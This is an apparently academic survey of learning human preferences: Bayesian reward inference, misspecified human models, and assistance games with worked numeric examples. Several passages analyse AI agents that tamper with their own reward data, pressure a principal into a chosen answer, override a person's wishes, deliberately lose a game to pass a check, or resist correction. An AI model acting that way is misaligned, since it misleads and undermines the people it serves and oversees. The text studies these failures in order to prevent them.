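In a 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter imagine a city that puts an AI in charge of its water, traffic and public funds. The AI learns what citizens want from their clicks on a website, discovers that it can submit preferences to itself, and soon approves all its own actions. If its likelihood treats every click as a citizen's approximately rational choice, the AI counts a thousand of its own clicks as the wishes of a thousand citizens. Everitt and Hutter point out in the reward tampering paper that a Boltzmann-rational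 likelihood does not describe data the agent has tampered with, because such data need not be rational.

In the earlier heroin example, the agent used one model to predict people's statements and another to interpret them. A designer can easily build such an agent by accident, by letting it learn from experience what people will say but giving it a fixed rule for inferring θ* from their answers.

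Suppose the agent assigns probability 0.5 to the principal wanting rocks and 0.5 to the principal wanting diamonds. Delivering rocks is worth 10 if the principal wants rocks, and delivering diamonds is worth 1 if the principal wants diamonds. Any other delivery is worth 0. If the agent asks honestly, the principal's answer is right 95% of the time, but if the agent applies pressure, the principal always says "rocks".

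- Without asking, the agent delivers rocks, for an expected reward of 0.5 × 10 = 5.
- If it asks honestly, it hears each answer half the time. After "rocks" it delivers rocks, for 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. After "diamonds" it delivers diamonds, for 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The average is 5.225.
- If it applies pressure, it hears "rocks" and delivers rocks. The principal still wants rocks only half the time, so this is really worth 5.

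An agent with a learned forecast and a fixed rule correctly predicts that pressure will produce the answer "rocks". It interprets this answer by the 95% rule and expects a reward of 9.5. It therefore chooses pressure over honest asking, even though this lowers the true expected reward from 5.225 to 5.

Now suppose the agent uses a single correct model for both jobs. Under pressure, the principal says "rocks" with probability 1 whichever object they want. The likelihoods are therefore equal, so the posterior stays at 0.5 and applying pressure is worth 5. This is no better than delivering rocks without asking and worse than asking honestly, so the agent has no incentive to apply pressure.

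The requirement behind this result is that the agent's forecast of each datum must equal the average of its likelihoods:

forecast of d after action a = Σ_θ P(θ | history) × P(d | θ, s, a).

For the flawed agent, the left side for "rocks" under pressure is 1, and the right side is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. Everitt and Hutter's integrated Bayesian agent meets the requirement automatically because it computes both sides from the same distribution.

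Coherence does not guarantee accuracy. If an agent used the 95% rule for both jobs, even under pressure, it would value pressure at 5.225, the same as honest asking, and have no reason to prefer it. But if pressure were slightly quicker, the agent would choose it, hear "rocks", and wrongly become 95% confident. After a few such experiences, its designer would notice the poor forecasts and might let it learn better ones. Unless the designer also changed the likelihood, better forecasts would give the agent an incentive to apply pressure.

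A learned forecast can sometimes correct the likelihood. If everyone says "rocks" under pressure, the likelihood of that answer must be 1 under both hypotheses. Milder pressure leaves more room. Suppose half of all principals want rocks, and gentle prompting makes 75% of them say "rocks". Several likelihoods fit this figure:

| Chance of "rocks" if they want rocks | Chance of "rocks" if they want diamonds | Probability that they want rocks after saying so |
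|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The designer still has to choose between them. The counterfactual agent described earlier avoids this particular task.

Everitt and Hutter (2018) describe a corruption test for designers who can't build a single integrated reasoner. The agent may follow a policy only if its future belief in each candidate reward function, averaged over its forecasts, equals its current belief. In the example, honest asking passes because 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5. Pressure fails because the agent expects to assign rocks a probability of 0.95 instead of its current 0.5.

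The test can also forbid harmless behaviour. If the forecasting part has learned enough about the principal to know that an honest answer will be "rocks", then asking honestly also moves the expected belief to 0.95 and fails the test. In some cases no policy passes. Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing the expected belief with the one the agent would expect under a default policy, which partly solves this. Since the test checks only averages, the agent in the earlier chess example would still pass if it pressed the button and lost on purpose.

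Some sets of hypotheses can give even a coherent agent with an accurate likelihood a reason to override someone's wishes. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that can leave a person alone or make them pursue a new goal. One hypothesis is that the person's original wishes still count after the override. Another, which the agent thinks very unlikely, is that the new goal becomes what the person really wants. The agent can choose a new goal that is extremely easy to achieve.

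Suppose the person would score 10 if left alone. After the override, they would score 8 by their original wishes and 500 by the new goal. If the agent gives the new goal a probability of 1%, it values the override at 0.99 × 8 + 0.01 × 500 = 12.92, which is more than 10. It therefore overrides the person's wishes, although it is 99% sure that this leaves them worse off.

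## Inference under a wrong model of the principal

Any likelihood a designer writes down will be wrong in places. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a complete account of how wishes turn into behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology. A model is misspecified when none of its hypotheses describes how the data arise. Bayes' rule still produces a posterior from a misspecified model, and that posterior can become highly concentrated.

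### Where the posterior ends up

Let g(d) be the true probability of a piece of data d. The usual measure of how badly a parameter θ predicts such data is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(g ‖ θ) = Σ_d g(d) × log[g(d) / P(d | θ)].

It is zero only if the predictions match the true probabilities exactly. After n independent pieces of data, the logarithm of the odds in favour of θ₁ over θ₂ has changed on average by

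n × [KL(g ‖ θ₂) − KL(g ‖ θ₁)].

The parameter with the smallest divergence therefore takes over in the long run, even if its own predictions are poor.

Suppose the principal wants diamonds, but answers the agent's questions on a form where "rocks" is already ticked, and leaves that tick in place 60% of the time. Unaware of this, the agent assumes that each answer is right 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.31 for the rocks hypothesis and 0.75 for the diamonds hypothesis. After 20 answers, the agent has typically seen "rocks" 12 times and "diamonds" 8 times. Eight of each cancel out, and each of the other four multiplies the odds in favour of rocks by 9. If the agent started from even odds, it now favours rocks by 9⁴ to 1, or 6,561 to 1. After 100 answers in the same proportions, the odds are about 10¹⁹ to 1.

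*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews the general theory. With enough data, and under standard conditions, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the parameter with the smallest divergence. Its width would be appropriate if the model were right, so a range with 95% posterior probability need not have a 95% chance of containing even that parameter. More data usually correct a bad prior but generally not a bad likelihood.

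*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) shows both effects in simulations where an observer infers the rewards of several options by watching someone who is still learning about them. When the observer was wrong about that person's prior, the errors were largest early on and generally shrank over 2,000 choices. An error remained when the observer assumed the wrong form of randomness in the choices.

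### Counting one mistake several times

An agent can also become overconfident by treating related data as independent. Suppose it asks one person three times which object to deliver and hears "rocks" each time. The person is right 95% of the time, so one answer favours rocks by 19 to 1. If the errors are independent, three answers favour rocks by 19³, or 6,859 to 1. But if the person's errors come from misreading a label, they will repeat any mistake all three times, so the second and third answers add nothing and the odds should still be 19 to 1.

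Starting from an even prior, the first agent becomes 99.985% confident that rocks are right, and the second becomes 95% confident. If delivering rocks gives a reward of 1 when rocks are right, the first agent would risk a loss of up to 6,859 when they are wrong, and the second a loss of up to 19. The first agent also has much less reason to ask someone else.

The same problem can arise across different kinds of feedback if the agent multiplies their likelihoods, as *MAVRL* does. A single false belief about the task could affect the principal's demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops.

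### Wrong assumptions about the principal's options

A shopper notices only the expensive peanuts, which have flashy packaging, and buys them. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered the cheaper pack will conclude that they like flashy packaging. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) uses this example to introduce an early study of what happens when the robot is wrong about which options the person considered.

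Freedman and colleagues simulated people and robots in four 20 × 20 gridworlds with lava and a goal. The person demonstrated the best route from one set, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. The robot knew the value of the goal but not the value of lava or of each step. For each kind of error, they generated six pairs of sets per gridworld. They measured regret, the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

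| Best route available to | Robot's set compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Smaller | 0.04 |
| Both | Larger | −0.04 |
| Both | Partly overlapping | −0.001 |
| Robot's set only | Larger | 0.228 |
| Robot's set only | Partly overlapping | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, because the error usually did not change the robot's best policy. The mean in the last row is high because of a few large losses, up to 24.7. In these cases, the person's least bad route was the worst one in the robot's set. For example, a person with two poor routes picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's set leaves out the other poor route and includes shorter routes with less lava, the robot infers that the person prefers long routes through lava.

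Swapping the two sets turns the error in the first row into the error in the second. Freedman and colleagues prove that regret averages zero if each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse and the person would make the same choice from either set. Real biases need not have this symmetry. In a fifth gridworld, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. This small mistake caused a regret of 0.666.

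They suggest giving the robot a large set of options. This makes the last row less likely but the fourth more likely, so it reduces the danger without removing it.

A later study, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), found a related problem with models that ignore limits on attention. It generated 100 drives by a simulated driver with limited attention, then looked for the rewards, noise levels and discount rate that best explained them. Even the best combination did not capture the driver's behaviour, because the fitted model assumed that the driver saw everything.

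### How much error the inference can tolerate

Small errors in the model of the principal can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove this for continuous actions. For any dataset, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every state and under every reward function, but whose inferred reward parameter has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The person departs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

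Their second theorem excludes such people by assuming "strong log-concavity". Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes vanilla less attractive to someone, raising it further must not make vanilla more attractive again. The average squared error in the reward parameter is then at most

(2/c) × average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the model,

where c is a positive constant that measures how strongly the assumption holds. Halving the divergence halves this limit. But the assumption can fail even in a simple navigation task.

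Hong and colleagues tested the more hopeful result in three gridworlds and in *Lunar Lander*, a spacecraft-landing game. They simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the effects of their actions or were still learning, and found that small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also trained a policy to imitate 10 human players, who often crashed because they didn't allow for gravity. As the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards this policy, the estimate of where the players wanted to land improved steadily. However, the unknown reward was a single number, and the theory assumes that the data uniquely identify the reward.

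*Human irrationality* had reported a less reassuring result a year earlier. When the learner had the correct model of a simulated person's bias, the type of bias made only a moderate difference to the inference. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann-rational choice did far more damage. For instance, a person who looks only four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

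The most general results come from two papers by Skalse and Abate, who ask which errors are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. The first, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), shows that a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice can tolerate many errors if it only needs to find the best policy in the same environment. This holds as long as the person takes every action some of the time and the best actions most often. If the learner needs to rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about β. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour cannot tolerate any errors.

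In the second, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how different two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies the same way. Even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can put the two reward functions about 0.5 apart, which means they have almost nothing in common.

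Potential-based shaping explains why the discount factor matters. Suppose the principal's discount factor is 0.90 but the agent assumes 0.91. According to the agent's model, adding 0.91Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move would not affect behaviour, so no data can count against it. With a discount factor of 0.90, this addition has the same effect on the choice of policy as adding 0.01Φ(s′) for each arrival in s′. If Φ is 1,000 for some room and zero elsewhere, each arrival in that room adds the equivalent of 10 to the reward, although the principal may not care about the room.

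A prior that makes such a large Φ improbable would limit the damage. Skalse and Abate note that excluding some reward functions could remove these counterexamples, as long as the true one is kept. They also prove that small errors in observed behaviour can cause serious errors in the inferred reward. Suppose a principal with β = 1 values diamonds 0.02 more than rocks. The principal would choose diamonds 50.5% of the time, or 49.5% if the preference were reversed. An error of one percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. The principal would lose only 0.02 from this mistake, but Skalse and Abate's measure does not account for the size of the loss.

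Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring errors by the ordinary distance between reward parameters. A reward function and its negative rank all policies in opposite orders, yet shrinking both makes the distance between them arbitrarily small. Skalse and Abate also look for any modelling errors that could cause harm, while Hong and colleagues test a few plausible ones. For a direct learning agent, the danger also depends on the prior probability of the harmful hypotheses, which neither group measured.

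A wrong β also does more harm to this agent than to the learners in these theorems. It rescales the inferred rewards, as Villin and colleagues show for a common form of noisy behaviour. This matters because a direct learning agent compares rewards across hypotheses and with the penalty for asking. Bajgar and colleagues tried four values of β in gridworlds, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations, and found that slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality was safer than overestimating it.

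### Mistaking means for ends

Alice may choose vegetables over ice cream because she enjoys them, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a slight confusion of means with ends can lead to the worst possible outcome.

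Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an unpleasant intermediate state, with a reward of −1, and then a goal with a large reward M. After the goal it returns to the common state. Each attempt to leave the common state succeeds with a small probability ε, but the agent can stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

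Suppose M = 100 and ε = 0.01. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward function is right about the other two states but gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, because people value it as a step towards the goal. Staying there then appears to earn 5 per step, and the full cycle only 105/102, or about 1.03. The agent therefore stays in the intermediate state forever and actually earns −1 per step, the lowest average possible.

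A common method of learning from comparisons can produce this mistake because it assumes that people judge a short clip of behaviour by the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips show single moves and people also consider where each clip leads, the method learns the long-term value of each state instead of its reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites evidence that people's preferences depend more on how far the behaviour falls short of the best available than on the rewards within the clip.

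A direct learning agent can avoid the mistake if its likelihood includes expected future rewards, as the Q-value formula for demonstrations does. The designer then also has to model what the principal expects to happen, because someone may value vegetables for a health benefit that the vegetables don't have.

### Principals without a reward function

A more fundamental objection is that people may not have a reward function to infer. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) bases this objection on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A reward function gives every outcome a number, so any two outcomes are either ranked or tied. If Berlin is right, some pairs are neither, so every θ is wrong. Spizzirri adds that assistance games cannot represent this possibility, because they assume that a person has a utility function and include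 uncertainty only about which one it is.

Suppose a principal can't rank A against B, and picks each half the time. A⁺ is a slightly better version of A, and the principal picks it over A 98% of the time. But they can't rank A⁺ against B either, and again pick each half the time. No reward function with Boltzmann-rational choice fits this behaviour, because if A and B have equal reward, the principal should also pick A⁺ over B 98% of the time. If the agent assumes Boltzmann-rational choice and sees each pair equally often, its posterior concentrates on the closest fit, in which the principal picks A⁺ over A 81% of the time and A⁺ over B 67% of the time. With enough data, the agent becomes certain that the principal prefers A⁺ to B, although the principal has no such preference.

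One reply is that θ can stand for something richer than a reward function, since Bayes' rule requires only that each θ predict the data. θ could specify several goals that the principal refuses to trade off, a rule for resolving conflicts between goals, or how the principal's values change over time.

Spizzirri thinks versions of this reply postpone the problem. An agent with several goals still has to choose a single policy, so it must weigh the goals against each other, choose arbitrarily or ask a person every time. Rules for resolving conflicts are themselves values that people disagree about. Updating the goals regularly helps, but the agent still works towards a fixed target between updates. AI systems may also change what a value means. For example, a user's consent to an assistant's actions means less if the assistant has spent months cultivating the user's trust.

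People with conflicting values also have to act, so the need to choose does not show that a richer θ is wrong. But Algorithm 4 averages numerical rewards, and if θ leaves two outcomes unranked, it has no single number to average. The designer then needs another decision rule, such as acting only when all the goals agree and otherwise asking, and loses the guarantee that the chosen policy has the highest expected intended reward. Spizzirri accepts that fixed goals are often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision, and considers them dangerous mainly in highly capable autonomous systems.

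### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to add the missing hypothesis, which in the example of the form is that an answer may have been preselected. Under the new model, a principal who wants diamonds says "rocks" 60% of the time, and one who wants rocks says it, for example, 98% of the time. The same 20 answers now favour diamonds by about 70 million to 1. But if the designer also lets the accuracy of the answers vary freely, a principal who wants rocks and is right 60% of the time fits the answers equally well, and the conclusion depends on the prior.

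An observer who assumes less about a person can generally infer less about what they want. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), the observer knows only that the person's average loss from mistakes goes to zero over time. The observer can infer which action the person prefers in each state, but nothing general about how they rank the others. Larger sets of hypotheses also take more computation, and Jewson warns that even very complex models can be misspecified.

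Alternatively, the agent can infer how noisy the principal is, by learning β or, in this example, the accuracy of the answers. It can also use a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a power w below 1:

P_w(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) × P(data | θ)^w.

The table shows what each method does with the answers on the form if the agent does not know about the preselected tick.

| Method | Odds for rocks after 20 answers | Odds for rocks after 100 answers |
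|---|---|---|
| Assume 90% accuracy | 6,561 to 1 | About 10¹⁹ to 1 |
| Use the best-fitting accuracy, 60% | 5 to 1 | 3,325 to 1 |
| Assume 90% accuracy, with w = 1/4 | 9 to 1 | 59,049 to 1 |

Both methods delay the false confidence, which gives the principal more time to notice the problem, but neither makes the agent favour diamonds. Tempering works better for repeated answers. If three answers share one error, w = 1/3 gives exactly the right odds of 19 to 1. If the answers are actually independent, this weight discards most of the evidence. Jewson describes several ways to set w, and notes that a single value generally can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter.

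Tempering also weakens the protection against influencing the data. Suppose the agent is 60% sure of diamonds, predicts that the principal will answer correctly with probability 90%, and updates with w = 1/2. Its probability for diamonds rises to 0.82 after "diamonds" and falls to 0.33 after "rocks". Weighted by the probability of each answer, these average 0.615 instead of 0.6. The agent can therefore expect to shift its belief towards diamonds just by asking, so the learning process is no longer unriggable.

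A generalised, or Gibbs, posterior replaces the log-likelihood with another measure of fit, such as one that gives less weight to extreme observations. This can stop a few strange answers from dominating the posterior. The designer must choose the measure and its scale, and different measures can lead to different conclusions from the same data.

A wrong model can also lead the agent to ask the wrong questions. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) uses a generalised posterior both to choose experiments and to learn from them. In one test, the learner had to find two hidden objects from the strength of their signals. When some measurements were corrupt, the standard method explored poorly and failed to find both objects, while the generalised method found them. Across the tests, the generalised method did about as well as the standard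 one when the model was right, and usually better when it was wrong. The tests covered outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, which are easier to correct than a consistent bias in what the principal says. The learning rate, which plays the role of w, is also hard to choose before there are any data.

Finally, the agent can check whether any of its hypotheses fits the principal's answers. If the principal wanted rocks and answered with 90% accuracy, the chance of seeing "diamonds" at least 8 times in 20 would be about 1 in 2,400. The diamonds hypothesis fits even worse. The agent could then return to a safe default policy, as Freedman and colleagues recommend when a person makes a choice the robot thought impossible. Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a related check on the orders a principal gives. Ryan Carey described a game in which a sign error makes a robot resist correction.

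These checks can cause false alarms. An agent that runs 1,000 of them, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, should expect about one even if its model is right. The checks also miss errors that don't affect the predictions. The reversed-sign explanation of a person's behaviour fits as well as the reasonable one, and three identical answers from someone who misread a label look the same as three correct ones. Jewson also describes sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the inference with slightly different models to see whether the conclusions change. This could reveal that the agent's choice depends on how it interprets the form, but only if someone thinks to include the preselected tick in one of the models.

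## Assistance games: when the principal knows the agent is learning

People who know that an agent is learning from them may behave differently than they would alone. Someone teaching a robot to make coffee might explain each step and show it where the spare supplies are, which takes longer but helps the robot learn. An agent that assumes people act only for the immediate result has a misspecified model of such a teacher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model teaching by treating the principal as a player in their assistance game.

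### The rules of the game

The players are a human, who is the principal, and a robot, which is the agent. The game has these parts:

- a set of states, and a set of actions for each player
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which depends on both the human's action a_H and the robot's action a_R
- a set Θ of reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)
- a prior over the starting state and θ
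- a discount factor γ

The game starts with a state and a reward parameter θ drawn from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, choose their actions, and see what the other did. Both receive the same reward, so the human benefits from teaching and the robot from learning, without a separate bonus for teaching or learning.

In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always the human's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that adopted a person's reward function as its own might learn to want coffee for itself. In the game, the robot learns to bring the person coffee.

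### Why the robot only needs its belief

The robot can base an optimal policy on just the current state and its posterior. To prove this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the two players with one imaginary coordinator, who sees the states and actions but not θ. This works because θ is the only private information in the game.

At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule that lists an action for every possible θ. The human knows the true θ and takes the action listed for it. Because the coordinator knows the rule, it can use Bayes' theorem to update its belief about θ from the human's action. The coordinator therefore faces a single-agent problem with a hidden state, and every pair of policies in the game corresponds to a coordinator policy that earns the same reward.

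In such a problem, the belief about θ, the hidden part, contains everything from the past that matters for future decisions. The human has seen the same events as the robot and can compute the same posterior to see what the robot still needs to learn.

### How teaching changes the likelihood

In the earlier paperclips-and-staples example, the human makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. A human who considers only their own two items gets 2θ from two paperclips, 2(1 − θ) from two staples, and 1 from one of each. Making one of each is therefore optimal only at θ = 0.5, where all three choices tie.

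Now suppose the human also considers how the robot will respond. If the human makes two of the same item, the robot makes 90 more of that item, and if the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each.

| Human makes | Value of the human's items | Value of the robot's items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 2(1 − θ) | 90(1 − θ) | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 2θ | 90θ | 92θ |

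Making one of each is now the human's best choice when 51 is at least as large as both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), so when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). At θ = 0.49, making one of each instead of two staples lowers the value of the human's items by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's items from 45.9 to 50. The robot's responses are also best given what each choice reveals, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

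A robot that assumes this teacher is an expert working alone sees one of each and concludes that θ is exactly 0.5. It still makes the right choice here, because 50 of each is best throughout the teaching range. But suppose an unexpected job requires a choice between 1,000 paperclips and 1,000 staples. The robot values both at 500, so it expects no gain from asking. If it had interpreted the human correctly, it would expect an exact answer to raise the reward by about 27.

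Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some games, if the robot assumes the human is acting as an expert and responds optimally, the human does better by acting differently. They therefore advise designers to expect experienced users to teach the robot.

Teaching also complicates the Bayesian update, in which the agent's policy otherwise cancels out. A teacher's choice depends on what they expect the robot to do next, so the likelihood has to include the robot's plan. For example, if the robot could make 60 of each instead of 50, the human would choose one of each for any θ between 31/92 and 61/92.

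### The navigation experiment

The 2016 paper also tested teaching with simulated humans on a grid. The human steered the robot for the first half of each episode, then the robot acted alone from a random position. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each based on the distance from a particular point. The robot inferred the weights using a method that assumes the human is a noisy expert.

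The simulated teacher chose the path τ with the highest value of

θ · φ(τ) − η × ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²,

where φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, φ_θ is the total the robot would expect to see on average if θ were true, and η sets how much weight the teacher gives to informing the robot. In one example with two areas of high reward, an expert went straight to the better area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. The teacher visited both.

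Across 500 random reward parameters, the robot lost less reward after watching the teacher than after watching the expert, with both 3 and 10 features. The teacher did best when the robot assumed an intermediate level of rationality. A robot that expects almost random behaviour learns nothing. If it expects near-perfect behaviour, many values of θ predict the same path, and the teacher cannot signal which one is right.

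### Misjudging whether someone is teaching

A real robot may not know whether a person is teaching. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that watches someone walk on pavement and must infer whether walking on the grass is also allowed. If grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching is equally likely to use either surface, while a teacher would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that starts from even odds and sees the person on the pavement becomes two-thirds sure that grass is forbidden if it assumes the person isn't teaching, and certain if it assumes they are.

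Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly expecting a teacher does at least as much harm as wrongly expecting a non-teacher. Call the human who isn't teaching H₀ and the robot that responds best to that human R₀. The teacher H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does, and R₁ is the best response to H₁. Writing U for the shared payoff,

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best response to its own human, and the middle one holds by the definition of H₁. The second and fourth terms are the mismatched pairs, and the payoff is lowest in the fourth, where the robot expects the human to teach but the human doesn't.

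They then tested the robots on demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment. The participants crossed grids with three colours of tile, each either safe or dangerous. Some were paid only for their own route, and others were also paid for how well a learner did after watching them. As the theorem predicts, the robot that expected a teacher did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the other robot did with people who were. But even with people who were trying to teach, it did slightly worse than the other robot, though the difference wasn't significant.

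One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When this mixture was simulated, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90%, too small a drop to explain the result. Giving the robot a mixed model that predicted people's actions better did not help. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a model can be better at predicting behaviour from θ but worse at inferring θ from behaviour. A designer who chooses a likelihood by its predictive accuracy alone can therefore choose the wrong one.

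### Faster exact solutions

The coordinator's problem is still hard because the coordinator has so many possible rules for the human. In a cooking game with two ingredients, each player can add either one or do nothing at each step. With six possible recipes, the coordinator has 3⁶ = 729 rules for the human and 3 actions for the robot, or 2,187 combinations at every step. In general, the number of combinations per step is |A_H|^|Θ| × |A_R|, where A_H and A_R are the players' sets of actions.

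Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to avoid searching through these rules. The standard algorithm plans backwards from the last step, so it already knows how the robot would respond to each human action. Since the human knows θ, the algorithm can calculate which action is best for the human under each θ:

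Q_H(s, a_H; θ) = Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R) × V(s′; θ, the robot's plan after a_H).

Here V is the value of following the rest of the plan. The algorithm keeps only the human's best action for each θ and searches over the robot's 3 actions. Malik and colleagues prove that this still finds an optimal policy.

| Recipes | Standard algorithm | Modified algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
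| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard algorithm failed to finish in two hours, and the modified one took five seconds. The modified algorithm also no longer requires the human to be perfectly rational, since it works with any known rule that turns Q-values into action probabilities, including Boltzmann-rational choice.

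The solutions include signals that nobody programmed. Suppose the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and both need bread and meat. A human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, while one who wants a sandwich waits a turn. Waiting doesn't help make the sandwich, but the robot can infer from it that the human doesn't want soup. The pair always made the right meal with these strategies, but failed up to half the time when the human acted as if alone and the robot interpreted the actions on that assumption.

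### Building houses in Minecraft

*AssistanceZero* applies the idea to a much larger game, in which a human builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft and an assistant helps without seeing the blueprint. The parameter θ is the whole blueprint. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The reward is +1 for each correct block placement or removal and −1 for each incorrect one.

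The researchers fixed a model of the human and trained only the assistant. They first tried PPO, a common method of learning by trial and error, but the assistant learned to build almost nothing, probably because most of its early attempts were wrong and lost reward. They then separated working out the goal from deciding what to do. Their new method extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible moves. A neural network reads the history and produces four outputs:

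- which assistant actions look promising
- how valuable the situation is
- the probability of each type of block at each position in the blueprint
- the probability of each possible next action by the human

The search simulates the human's next action and updates the blueprint probabilities. It then averages the reward over the possible blueprints, which approximates subjective expected reward. Because the simulated action changes the probabilities, the assistant can plan for what it will learn.

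The table gives the results for houses that were not in the training set, with a simulated human who imitated real players.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO with memory removed and extra training signals | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| New method | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

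One of the extra signals rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks, which the researchers warn could give it a reason to stop the human from building. The new method also depended on the network's memory, which has to serve as the posterior. In a separate test without that memory, the assistant's share fell from about 25% to roughly zero.

The choice of human model also affected how helpful the assistant was. The researchers compared eight models, using recordings of five people who built houses with and without help. Two models planned for maximum reward, one of them approximately Boltzmann-rational. These two predicted people's actions poorly and produced the least helpful assistants. They also built far too fast, completing at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while people completed 42%. Models that only imitated people predicted their actions well but built too slowly. Combining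 imitation with planning gave a realistic building speed and the best assistants.

In the final test, 16 people each built a house four times: alone, with this assistant, with one trained to imitate an expert helper, and with a human expert. They rated this assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. This assistant also reduced the number of building actions they needed. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. When they removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

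### Settling the goal in one step

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) look for games that are easy to solve because one human action can reveal the goal. In their example, the players have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The goal is either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong block loses 1.

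A human who wants the wide shape must place a block at the side. One who wants the tall shape and isn't teaching chooses either position with equal probability. If the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is b, then after seeing a block at the side its posterior is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, this is only 1/3, so the robot puts its block on top. If the human had started on top, the robot would have been sure of the tall shape and put its block at the side. So the human cannot get the wide shape, even if the robot assumes they are perfectly rational. This is true whenever b is below 1/3.

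The proposed robot reasons through four levels:

1. A human acts as though alone.
2. A robot interprets the human's actions on that assumption, and responds with some randomness.
3. A teaching human chooses the action that leads to the best result with that robot.
4. The final robot interprets the human as that teacher.

The randomness at the second level breaks the tie for a human who wants the tall shape. The robot is more likely to respond with the wrong move if they put a block at the side than if they put it on top, so they start on top. The final robot can therefore take a block at the side as a clear request for the wide shape.

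With b = 0.2, perfectly rational teaching and robots that always pick their best response, the average rewards are as follows:

| Human | Robot that expects no teaching | Robot that expects teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Not teaching | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Teaching | 1.6 | 2 |

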